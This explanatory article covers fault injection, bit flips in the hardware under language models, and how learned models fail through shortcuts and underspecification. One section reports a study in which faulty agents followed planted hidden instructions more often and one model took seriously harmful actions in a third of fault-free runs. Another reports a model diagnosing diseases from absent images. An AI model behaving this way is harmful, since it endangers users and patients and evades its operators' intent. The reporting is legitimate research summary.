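# Fault models and the failures of learned AI systems

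## What does fault injection assume about how systems fail?

Fault injection tests a computer system by breaking part of it on purpose and watching what the rest does. In the 1970s engineers did this by shorting connections on circuit boards. They now also fire heavy ions at chips, overwrite memory from software, and simulate faults in circuits that haven't been built yet. Waiting for failures to happen on their own would take too long, since a dependable system may run for years between them, as Benso and Di Carlo (2011) point out in *The Art of Fault Injection*. Car makers routinely use the method in safety work, and the US nuclear regulator has published research on using it to supply figures for risk models of digital control systems in power plants.

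Fault injection needs a fault model, a description of which faults can occur, where, and sometimes how often. Engineers can write one for a chip, but it is much less clear what they should write for an AI system built on a trained neural network, because such a system can do something harmful while every part of it works.

### Fault, error and failure

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew out of committee work that began in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so somebody has to decide what counts as the cause.

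Suppose a hospital infusion pump stores its flow rate, in millilitres an hour, as a four-digit binary number, and a manufacturing defect means the memory cell for the eights digit can only hold 0. A nurse sets the rate to 5, which is 0101 in binary. The eights digit should be 0 anyway, so the defect has no effect and the fault is dormant. The next patient needs 12, which is 1100. The cell can't hold the 1, so the memory holds 0100, which is 4. The fault is now active and the wrong number is an error, though it hasn't affected the patient yet. If the nurse changes the setting to 6 before starting the pump, the error disappears. If the pump's software reads the number first, the error spreads to the motor speed, and once the motor turns at a third of the proper speed, the pump has failed. The failed pump is then a fault for the ward that relies on it.

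Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues explain that the system may contain redundancy, sometimes by accident, or the corrupted part of the state may never be needed. Fault injection measures how often each of these prevents a failure, and how often an error causes one.

### What a fault model contains

The pump's bad cell is an example of a stuck-at fault, a point in a circuit that holds 0 (or 1) whatever value the rest of the circuit sends it. Real defects are more complicated, such as neighbouring wires that touch or a transistor that switches too slowly, but stuck-at faults are useful because engineers can count them. A circuit with 1,000 signal lines has 2,000 possible single stuck-at faults, two per line. Allowing two faults at once adds about two million combinations, so test engineers usually assume one at a time and trust that tests good enough for single faults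 will also catch most combinations.

In a bit flip, a memory cell or register changes from 0 to 1 or the reverse, and the hardware then keeps working normally with the wrong value. High-energy particles can cause this, and they are the suspected cause of an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without any command for four or five seconds. Airbus (2025) announced four weeks later that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and around 6,000 aircraft needed a change of software or hardware. The Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, found no burst of solar particles that day and thought a cosmic ray was more likely. A flipped bit leaves no broken part for investigators to find, and Airbus reached its explanation by elimination, after a test simulator had ruled out the other scenarios.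 When Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* in May 2026, the official US investigation was still open.

A bit flip happens at a particular moment, so a fault model for flips must specify times as well as locations. Benso and Di Carlo calculate the number of possible faults as M × L × T, where M is the number of kinds of fault, L is the number of locations, and T is the number of instants at which a fault could occur. For one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) and a program that runs for a million clock cycles, there are about 8.2 billion possible single flips. Testers therefore inject only a sample, and their conclusions depend on how they drew it.

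### An experiment, step by step

For example, in a fault-injection campaign at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Tung, Huang and colleagues (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026) simulated the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, the kind of processor companies use to train large AI models.

The testers injected a single stuck-at fault in each run, with locations drawn evenly across the processor's logic. Stuck-at faults are permanent, so the testers did not need to choose when to inject them; for a bit flip, they would also have picked a clock cycle. They then chose 63 small programs for the processor to run, each exercising an operation such as addition or matrix multiplication. A fault that a program never touches reveals nothing, so they discarded locations that the program's inputs could not reach. For one representative program, this cut the candidate locations from 6,925 to 1,507.

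Then the team ran each program on the undamaged design, called the golden run, and saved the contents of memory as a baseline. Next they injected one fault, ran the program again and classified the outcome. A run that took more than twice the normal time counted as a hang, and one in which the hardware raised an alarm counted as a detected error. For the remaining runs, they compared memory with the golden copy bit by bit. If the two matched, the fault had done no harm, and any difference counted as silent data corruption, which is a wrong result with no warning. The campaign used over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions, compared with 28,000 hangs and detected errors.

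Other injectors sort outcomes in nearly the same way. *CHAOS* (2026), a tool for a widely used processor simulator, has a category for crashes. *BitIR* (2026), which injects faults into GPU programs, counts a result as unharmed if it matches the golden reference within a tolerance that somebody has to set. The categories apply to the infusion pump as follows.

| Outcome | Comparison with the golden run | In the infusion pump |
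|---|---|---|
| Masked | Same result | The rate is 5, and the stuck cell should hold 0 anyway |
| Detected error | An alarm, and no usable result | A check on the stored rate fails, and the pump stops and beeps |
| Crash or hang | No result, or none in time | The pump's software freezes |
| Silent data corruption | A different result and no alarm | The pump delivers 4 ml an hour where the nurse set 12 |

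The last step is to estimate fault coverage from the counts. Fault coverage is the probability that a protection mechanism works, given that a fault of the relevant kind has occurred. It is easy to get wrong, as Benso and Di Carlo show with a program that has two branches, A and B, of about equal size. A tester injects 1,000 faults across the code but uses inputs that only run B. About 500 of the faults land in A and have no effect. Suppose the other 500 all cause errors and the protection catches 450 of them. The tester could truthfully report that 95% of injected faults did no harm. But the coverage is 90%, with a sampling error of two to three percentage points either way, and the experiment provides no information about branch A.

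Estimating how often faults go unhandled also requires combining coverage with the rate at which faults occur. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, a coverage of 90% leaves one unhandled fault in about 100,000 hours. But the experiment can't supply the fault rate, because the testers caused the faults themselves. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997) list this among the method's limits in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, noting that injection uses emulated faults and gives no mean time between failures. That figure has to come from records of machines in use.

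The result is only as good as the fault model, and researchers don't always choose one for good reasons. Benso and Di Carlo suspect that many use the single bit flip because it is the easiest fault to inject, since they only have to stop the program, change one bit and let it continue. It would have been a poor choice for the simulated GPU, where Tung and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, compared with 72–98% in reports on ordinary processors.

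In software, too, the results of fault injection depend on how the faults are produced. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares three sets of programming faults in the cloud platform OpenStack, one produced by fixed rules and two written by language models. Catastrophic outcomes made up 4.3% of the results for the rule-based set and 28.6% and 22.7% for the other two. Each set had only a little over twenty faults, so 4.3% is a single fault and the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the rule-based set exposed more silent failures, seven against two and four, so neither approach was harsher in every respect.

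### Three units and a vote

Engineers inject faults mostly to check whether a system's protection works. In the classic form of protection, three identical units do the same calculation and a voter passes on whatever result at least two of them agree on. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) calculates how much this improves reliability and credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. Let each unit fail with probability p, independently of the others, and let the voter never fail.

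The vote goes wrong if two units fail or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, and the remaining unit has to work, which gives 3p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. Adding the two gives

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.01 this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. Three units that each fail one time in a hundred therefore make a system that fails about three times in ten thousand, roughly 34 times less often than a single unit. The gain shrinks as the units get worse and disappears at p = 0.5. Above that, voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that splitting a computer with a 37% chance of surviving its mission into 60 modules and tripling each one could raise that chance to 95%.

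This all assumes that the units fail independently. Suppose each unit still fails one time in a hundred, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a power surge, that disables all three. The vote now fails with probability 0.00124, about four times the earlier figure. If every failure has a shared cause, the probability is 0.01, and three units are no more reliable than one. The vote also protects only what passes through it. Daniels suspects, though only as a guess, that the A320's new software included a function that the other channels did not cross-check.

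The experiment and the calculation together depend on three assumptions. One is that engineers can list the faults, which they never do perfectly, even for hardware. Tung and colleagues used stuck-at faults partly because commercial simulators do not generally support more accurate models, and they argue that most other local defects would spread along the same paths and leave similar traces. That is an informed judgement, because people know what a chip consists of and how its parts wear out.

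Fault injection also assumes that testers know what correct behaviour looks like. They use the golden run as the standard, which works well for broken hardware. But the golden run only records what the system did when no fault was injected. If the pump's programmer confused two units of measurement, the golden run contains that error, and a faulty run that matches the golden run exactly is recorded as masked. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly name a simulation or a reference unit as the standard for physical faults, and generally the specification for faults that arose in development.

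The third assumption is that faults occur independently in each copy of a redundant system. A tester can inject a fault and observe the result without this assumption, but anyone who uses the results to argue that a redundant system will rarely fail relies on it. The assumption is often reasonable for physical wear, but it does not hold for a design fault, which is present in every copy.

### Learned models, and the argument against

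A learned model is a function whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are fitted to data or reward, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Training sets the weights. A training program gives the model an example, scores the output, calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the score, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Nobody picks the individual weights or writes down what each is for. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights normally stay fixed, and a long series of multiplications and additions turns an input, represented as a row of numbers, into an output, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence.

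*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of such a function f by looking at its inputs:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · 1_f(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, Pr(x) is how often x occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chance in this formula lies entirely in which inputs turn up. Imagine a pedestrian detector that is wrong on every picture taken in thick fog and right on all the others. In a town where 1% of pictures are foggy it fails with probability 0.01. Move it to a coast where 20% are foggy and the probability is 0.2, though not one weight has changed. Now put three copies of it behind a voter and give them the same camera picture. They are all right together or all wrong together, so in the first town the vote fails with probability 0.01, and the 0.000298 of the earlier calculation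 is out of reach.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) sets out much of the case against applying hardware methods to systems like this. Khlaaf mainly criticises failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail. The technique was developed for components with known functions and measured rates of random failure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design, which only a change to the design removes. Khlaaf argues that learned models inherit this problem and that their scale and complexity make it worse. The argument extends easily to fault injection, since an injection campaign on hardware takes its list of faults from the same kind of knowledge about parts. Khlaaf also appeals to the non-deterministic behaviour of learned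 models. This seems the weakest of the reasons, since the fog-blind detector is deterministic, which is why tripling it does not help.

The strongest form of the argument is that fault injection tests how a system responds when some part of it departs from the computation its makers built, but many AI failures involve no such departure. The chips work, the weights are the ones that training produced, and the network computes exactly what those weights specify. The result is still wrong, because nobody foresaw the input or because training instilled a goal nobody intended. A list of ways for parts to break does not include these failures, because no part broke. Comparison with the golden run does not expose them either, since the undamaged model gives the same wrong result, and redundant copies repeat the error. A model could therefore survive every fault on the list, with a coverage of 100%,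 and still fail arbitrarily often in use.

Hardware faults remain real under this conclusion, and testers could still find it useful to inject something other than broken parts. Nor does the conclusion depend on AI being unprecedented. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that operating systems and databases were surprising their designers long before machine learning, and that even full knowledge that a component works correctly does not establish that the whole system is safe. Learned models add components that often lack a written specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) names precise specifications as one of the foundations of traditional safety arguments in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, put the resulting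 failures in a class of their own, "reasoning failures", which often appear when the data a model receives in operation drift away from its training data.

The argument is most open to attack in its use of the word "fault". It treats a fault as a broken part, but the 2004 definition covers anything judged to be the cause of an error, including mistakes in design and specification. Under that definition, the fog-blind detector does have a fault, perhaps a training set with too few foggy pictures, and the testers' list was just too short. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes a similar view and sorts the failures of learned models into the established categories of physical, development and interaction faults. In practice, though, most of these faults do not map directly onto the inputs a model receives, so it is hard to find the pictures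 that would trigger a development fault, particularly when they look like ordinary ones.

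## What does fault injection show when the hardware under an AI model breaks?

Silent data corruption already disrupts the training of large AI models, which runs on thousands of chips for weeks. Tung and colleagues cite reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 processors, and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini.

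The classical method fits hardware faults in AI models well, since testers can list the places where a bit might flip and use the undamaged model for the golden run. The unfamiliar part comes between the flip and the answer, when the wrong number passes through billions of further multiplications and additions.

### One flipped bit

Computers store most of a network's numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction. For ordinary numbers the value is

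value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The number 0.2 equals 1.6 × 2⁻³, so the computer stores a fraction of 0.6 and an exponent of 124. Engineers number the bits from 0, the lowest bit of the fraction, up to 31, the sign. The effect of a single flip depends heavily on which bit it changes.

| Bit flipped | What the bit belongs to | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.19999999 |
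| 22 | Highest bit of the fraction | 0.1375 |
| 23 | Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.4 |
| 30 | Highest bit of the exponent | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| 31 | Sign | −0.2 |

The highest exponent bit is worth 128, so switching it on multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is off in every number smaller than 2, which covers nearly all the weights of a typical network. A flip there therefore almost always makes a small number enormous, and hardly ever the reverse. (Numbers from 1 up to 2 turn into the format's codes for infinity or "not a number", which software can at least check for.)

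Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, traced this same flip through a language model. A register, a small store inside the processor, held 6.8 × 10³⁷ instead of about 0.2. Later instructions multiplied other values by the bad one, and the model's output was wrong with no warning. The team also injected 500 flips at each of several chosen bit positions. Flips in bits 0 to 12 silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs, while flips in bit 30 did so in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. Flipping the sign bit did far less harm than flipping bit 30.

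The damage from a flipped bit depends partly on the number format. The 16-bit format float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small number by 65,536, turning 0.2 into about 13,100. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, like float32, so the same flip multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared how well models recover from flips in four kinds of format and found that they recovered less well in bfloat16 than in float32, float16 or whole-number formats.

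### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

Most of the work in a network consists of weighted sums. Each output of a layer is

yⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢ · xᵢ,

where the xᵢ are the values coming in, called activations, and the wⱼᵢ are the weights. Suppose a flip adds an amount δ to one weight. Only one output of that layer changes, by δ · xᵢ, but it changes again for every word the model reads or writes until somebody reloads the weights. If the flip adds δ to an activation instead, every output of the layer can change at once, though the next pass through the network computes that activation afresh. Either way, the following layer mixes the error into all of its own outputs.

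Most such errors still don't affect the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score and, in the simplest setting, picks the highest, so an error too small to change which token scores highest leaves the text unchanged. Earlier in the network, some functions flatten extreme values, and bypass connections carry earlier values around each block of layers undamaged. Normalisation steps, which rescale a row of numbers to a standard size, also reduce moderate errors. They can make an enormous error worse, because dividing the whole row by the size of one bad number shrinks all the correct numbers almost to zero.

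Huang and colleagues built an injector called LLMFI to measure where errors persist. They tested three open models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, on 13 tasks in reasoning, multilingual understanding, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit in a randomly chosen weight or activation while the model was reading the prompt, producing the first token of its answer, or producing a later token. The team repeated this ten times for every question, using about 3,000 GPU hours in all. LLMFI always takes the highest-scoring token, whereas chat systems usually pick tokens partly at random, so any difference from the fault-free "golden" run must come from the fault.

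The average damage was modest. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, activation faults at the first token lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, the largest drop on any multiple-choice task. On the programming test HumanEval, weight faults at the first token lowered it from 42.4% to 37.4%. Faults after the first token barely affected multiple-choice results, since the first token already contains the answer. Faults in the last three of the Microsoft model's 32 blocks did slightly more damage than earlier ones, presumably because fewer layers remained to absorb them. The position of the flipped bit mattered much more than the block. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered the Microsoft model's BoolQ accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

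These figures are net, because a fault that turns a wrong answer into a right one cancels out a fault that does the opposite. More answers therefore changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. LLMFI also flips bits only in the network's own numbers, whereas a real processor handles memory addresses too. Chai and colleagues corrupted individual GPU instructions and found that a single flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average across six small models, and eight flips disturbed 85.6%. Many of those runs crashed, often because a flip had produced an illegal address, but a crash at least alerts the operator.

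Redundancy helps against faults like these, but as with the three units and their voter, it may not protect against a fault in something the copies share. Huang and colleagues had a model compute its first token twice and compare the results. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and added only 3.4% to the wait for the first token. Most of the faults it missed had already corrupted the model's stored record of the prompt. Both calculations read that record, so they could produce the same wrong token.

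It is less clear how well random bit flips represent real hardware faults. In the GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated, about half of the corrupted values had turned into zero, and exponent bits flipped least often. An injector that is equally likely to flip any bit therefore probably exaggerates the worst case for permanent defects in a chip's logic. Equal chances are easier to defend for particles striking memory, because what a bit represents doesn't affect whether a particle hits it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) instead describes training models on real machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. Defects in such machines often corrupt results only under certain conditions or after long stress, which a single random flip does not imitate.

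### Damaged agents

A language-model agent calls software tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, so a wrong output may cause further errors, or the agent may get a chance to correct it. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, followed faults through whole tasks. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place until the run ended. They chose two because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs can repair a single flipped bit. Huang and colleagues had found that the second flip lowered scores further. Averaged over the 13 tasks, the Microsoft model scored 65.5% undamaged, 64.0% with one bit of a weight flipped and 61.9% with two.

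The agent experiment covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each task. An agent can behave differently between runs even without a fault, so Rubey and colleagues compared rates across many runs instead of checking each run against a single golden run. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

On smart-home commands, the share of fully correct results fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output rose from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Some damaged models got stuck repeating one token until they reached the length limit. These "token storms" accounted for 96% of the extra output across all the benchmarks, and no agent recovered from one. Agents did better after sending a tool a malformed request. Some compared the request with the tool's required format and tried again, and depending on the model, agents completed 3.3% to 25.9% of these tasks.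 In a few runs, the agent worked fluently and sent valid requests that contained a wrong number or went to the wrong recipient. A format check would not catch these errors, which are the agent's version of silent data corruption.

Rubey and colleagues also tested whether faults made the agent easier to hijack through hidden instructions planted in material it reads. On average, the faults changed the success rate of these attacks by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of three models. The team then took one fault that had let an attack through and reran Qwen3.6 with that fault on every task. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, against 56% before the damage, so an operator who checked only task completion would not have noticed a problem. Because the team chose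 this two-bit fault for having already caused a failure, the rerun shows how much harm such a fault can do but not how often that happens.

Another benchmark places the agent in situations where it could take a seriously harmful action. Qwen3.6 took such an action in 33.3% of runs without faults and 42.2% of runs with them. For the other two models, the rate fell slightly under faults, from 5.6% to 3.4% and from 5.6% to 4.5%. Because one rate rose and two fell, chance may explain much of this, and Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics. Qwen3.6's 33.3% rate without faults is more troubling than the increase. Even if the faults caused the whole increase, the rate without faults would still account for nearly four-fifths of the rate with them.

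### When the golden run is already wrong

Tests of hardware faults treat the trained model as correct, an assumption that Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) stated openly in *TensorFI*. TensorFI was an early general-purpose fault injector for programs written with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. It copies the network's chain of operations, can corrupt the result of any operation in the copy, and compares the final output with the original's. Chen and colleagues used it on a dozen programs, with 10,000 injections for each program and setting. They assumed that faults occur "neither in the ML algorithms, nor in the parameters", because otherwise they could not have used the fault-free run to recognise a corrupted result. They also assumed that all inputs were correct, and they left out training because, they reasoned, people can check a trained model's results.

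*Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents the successor tool, which can also flip bits in the weights. The standard of comparison was still the output of the weights that training produced.

This is reasonable for somebody who wants to know whether a faulty chip will change a model's answers, but it misleads anyone who reads "masked" as "correct". SqueezeNet, one of the networks in the 2020 tests, identified the object in a photograph correctly only 52.9% of the time with no fault at all. If testers showed it 1,000 photographs, injected a fault each time, and every answer matched the golden run, they would record 1,000 masked faults, even though about 471 of the answers would be wrong. If a fault happened to correct a wrong answer, they would have to record it as silent data corruption.

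The tests also included a driving model that outputs a steering angle. Without faults, its angle differed from the recorded one by 12.64 degrees on average. Chen and colleagues counted a fault as causing corruption only if it changed the model's output by more than a threshold, and the smallest threshold they used was 15 degrees. At that threshold, a fault that increases the steering error from 13 degrees to 27 does not count as corruption, because it changes the angle by only 14 degrees, but a fault that eliminates a 16-degree error does.

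Testers can avoid confusing "masked" with "correct" by using only questions that the undamaged model gets right, as Chai and colleagues did on the tasks they scored by accuracy. A masked fault then does leave a correct answer, but the experiment excludes every question the undamaged model got wrong. GPT-2 solved 1.14% of a set of school mathematics problems, so its fault-injection result on that set covers about one problem in 88.

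Huang and colleagues kept all the questions and scored them against the correct answers, which caused a different problem. On a two-option task in less widely spoken languages, their models did little better than chance, and faults barely changed the scores. A model that guesses between two options scores 50%, and a fault that replaces one guess with another does not change that, so the least capable model can look the most robust. Huang and colleagues concluded that such results are informative only when the undamaged model is already good at the task.

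When hardware damages a model, a clean copy usually exists to compare it with. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) describes how to locate flipped bits in a language model through this comparison, and offers a fallback for when no clean copy is available. An operator who suspects a flipped bit can normally reload the original file. If the flaw came from training, the original file contains it too, so there is no clean copy to reload.

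### Broken software around an intact model

A model can also seem to get worse when its weights and chips are fine. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, one of which was an ordinary bug.

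The agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code instead deleted it at every later turn of that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

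The terms fault, error and failure fit this case well. The fault was a mistake in the code that lay dormant until a session had been idle for an hour. The error was the missing reasoning, and the failure was the poor help that users received. The code also had a clear specification, yet the bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Two unrelated internal changes had hidden the bug from staff. Early on, Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. A golden run is much less useful when healthy behaviour varies this much.

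Such bugs are only one kind of fault that can occur around a model. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and catalogued many other kinds, including wrongly encoded data, outdated model files, bad configuration paths and lost network packets. They also found gaps between the faults that injection tools could simulate and the failures that had occurred in AI systems. Anyone investigating a misbehaving model therefore has good reason to check the surrounding software before attributing the problem to the weights.

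The other two changes at Anthropic are harder to describe as broken parts, because both worked as intended. On 4 March the company lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to cut long waits, and users found the agent less intelligent afterward. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which, combined with other changes to the instructions, made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. Staff later removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

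## How can a learned model fail when nothing in it is broken?

Suppose a network learns from examples x₁ to xₙ, with correct answers y₁ to yₙ. Training looks for weights w that make the average

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where f_w is the function that the weights specify and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. Developers then check the network on further examples from the same source, which they held back from training. An input of a kind that appears in neither set has no influence on the average, and a rare kind has very little. The network still gives some answer to such inputs, but nothing in the procedure makes it a good one.

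### The classifier that looks at snow

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. It gives no source, but researchers have built a similar classifier on purpose. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

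Take a bear-or-dog classifier that uses only the background and answers "bear" if there is snow. Half of its training photos show bears. Of the bears, 98% stand in snow, and 98% of the dogs do not. Its accuracy is

½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.98.

Now install it on the edge of a town where bears and dogs turn up equally often, and where snow lies on the ground for a share s of the time, whichever animal comes by. The classifier gets the bears right when there is snow and the dogs right when there isn't, so its accuracy is

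½ × s + ½ × (1 − s) = 0.5,

whatever the value of s. A coin toss would do as well. Yet, like the fog-blind detector, the classifier performs the same computation in both places. A rival rule that went by the animal's shape and was right 97% of the time everywhere would be far more useful in the town, but on the training photos it would lose to the snow rule by a percentage point.

Even when shape is a perfect guide, a classifier often still relies on snow, although it could do better by ignoring it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A small calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose shape is coded as +1 for a bear and −1 for a dog, and background as +1 for snow and −1 for none. The classifier computes a × shape + b × background and answers "bear" if the total is positive. Both weights start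 at zero. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average, which is 1 for shape and 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for background. After one step the classifier therefore relies on snow almost as heavily as on shape. In units of that step, a bear in snow scores 1.96 and a bear on grass scores 0.04, barely above zero.

In this toy case, the snow weight would become negligible beside the shape weight if training never stopped, but real training does stop. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a second cause, rooted in the geometry of the data, that would affect classifiers even if training never stopped. In one test, they divided handwritten digits into low and high and attached an artificial background value to each. The more closely the background matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the match, although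 the digits alone were enough to separate the two groups.

### Accidental correlations

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the effect on a full-sized image network. They combined bird photographs with backgrounds from another collection so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. The trained network classified every training photo correctly, including those 56. On new photos, its accuracy was 97.3% overall but only 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the team stopped training early, accuracy on new photos was 93.8% on average but 6.7% for the worst combination.

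The network did much better when Sagawa and colleagues trained it to reduce its loss on the worst combination and also penalised large weights, scoring 84.6% on that combination and 96.6% overall. But the method needs a label for the background of every training photo, so somebody must already suspect that the background matters.

The correlation in the composite bird photos was deliberate, but networks also learn shortcuts from correlations that nobody intended. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorted the mistakes of many networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. One photo of a ski mask and the Alps, with no skis in it, was classified as "ski". For the best networks, such correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects, and this share grew as networks became more accurate.

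Current systems that handle both text and pictures can do well on visual tests without the pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time (two versions of Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models described images that did not exist and kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, so a model that normally scores 80% would still score around 60%. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used the wording of the questions and regularities in how people built the benchmark.

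This is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about the models. It shows that the questions can be answered without the pictures, but a model may still use a picture when it has one, and the 70–80% includes lucky guesses. Even so, developers who train or select models on such questions do little to reward using the picture. The consequences could be serious in a clinic, where an upload can fail. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times each. It named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, and its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack. Not every model behaves this way. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on 175 medical questions without their images, well below the 20% expected from guessing, because it frequently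 refused to answer.

Models can also learn shortcuts from text alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open language model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% in a pattern belonging to another type. It still scored 93% in the familiar pattern when the team replaced key words with their opposites. Similarly, a model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" with "France" may give the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?"

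The team had built that correlation in, so they also looked for it in models they had not trained. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 dropped from 85% to 48% at classifying the sentiment of short messages when the question followed another task's pattern. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% either way on the same comparison, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), accidental associations in training text lead models to give wrong answers confidently and consistently, and larger models do this too. Asking a model several times and comparing the answers may therefore not expose these errors.

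### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training selects the snow rule when it has the best training score available. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they thought cancerous. Anyone who retrained that network on the same photos would expect the same defect. Often, though, training is underspecified, which means that many different sets of weights score almost equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

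One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns. The first, β, is the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts reveal nothing else. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both fit the first weeks perfectly. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

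1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which is 3% for the first disease and 40% for the second. A program that fits the early data will report one of the two, or something in between, depending on where it started its search.

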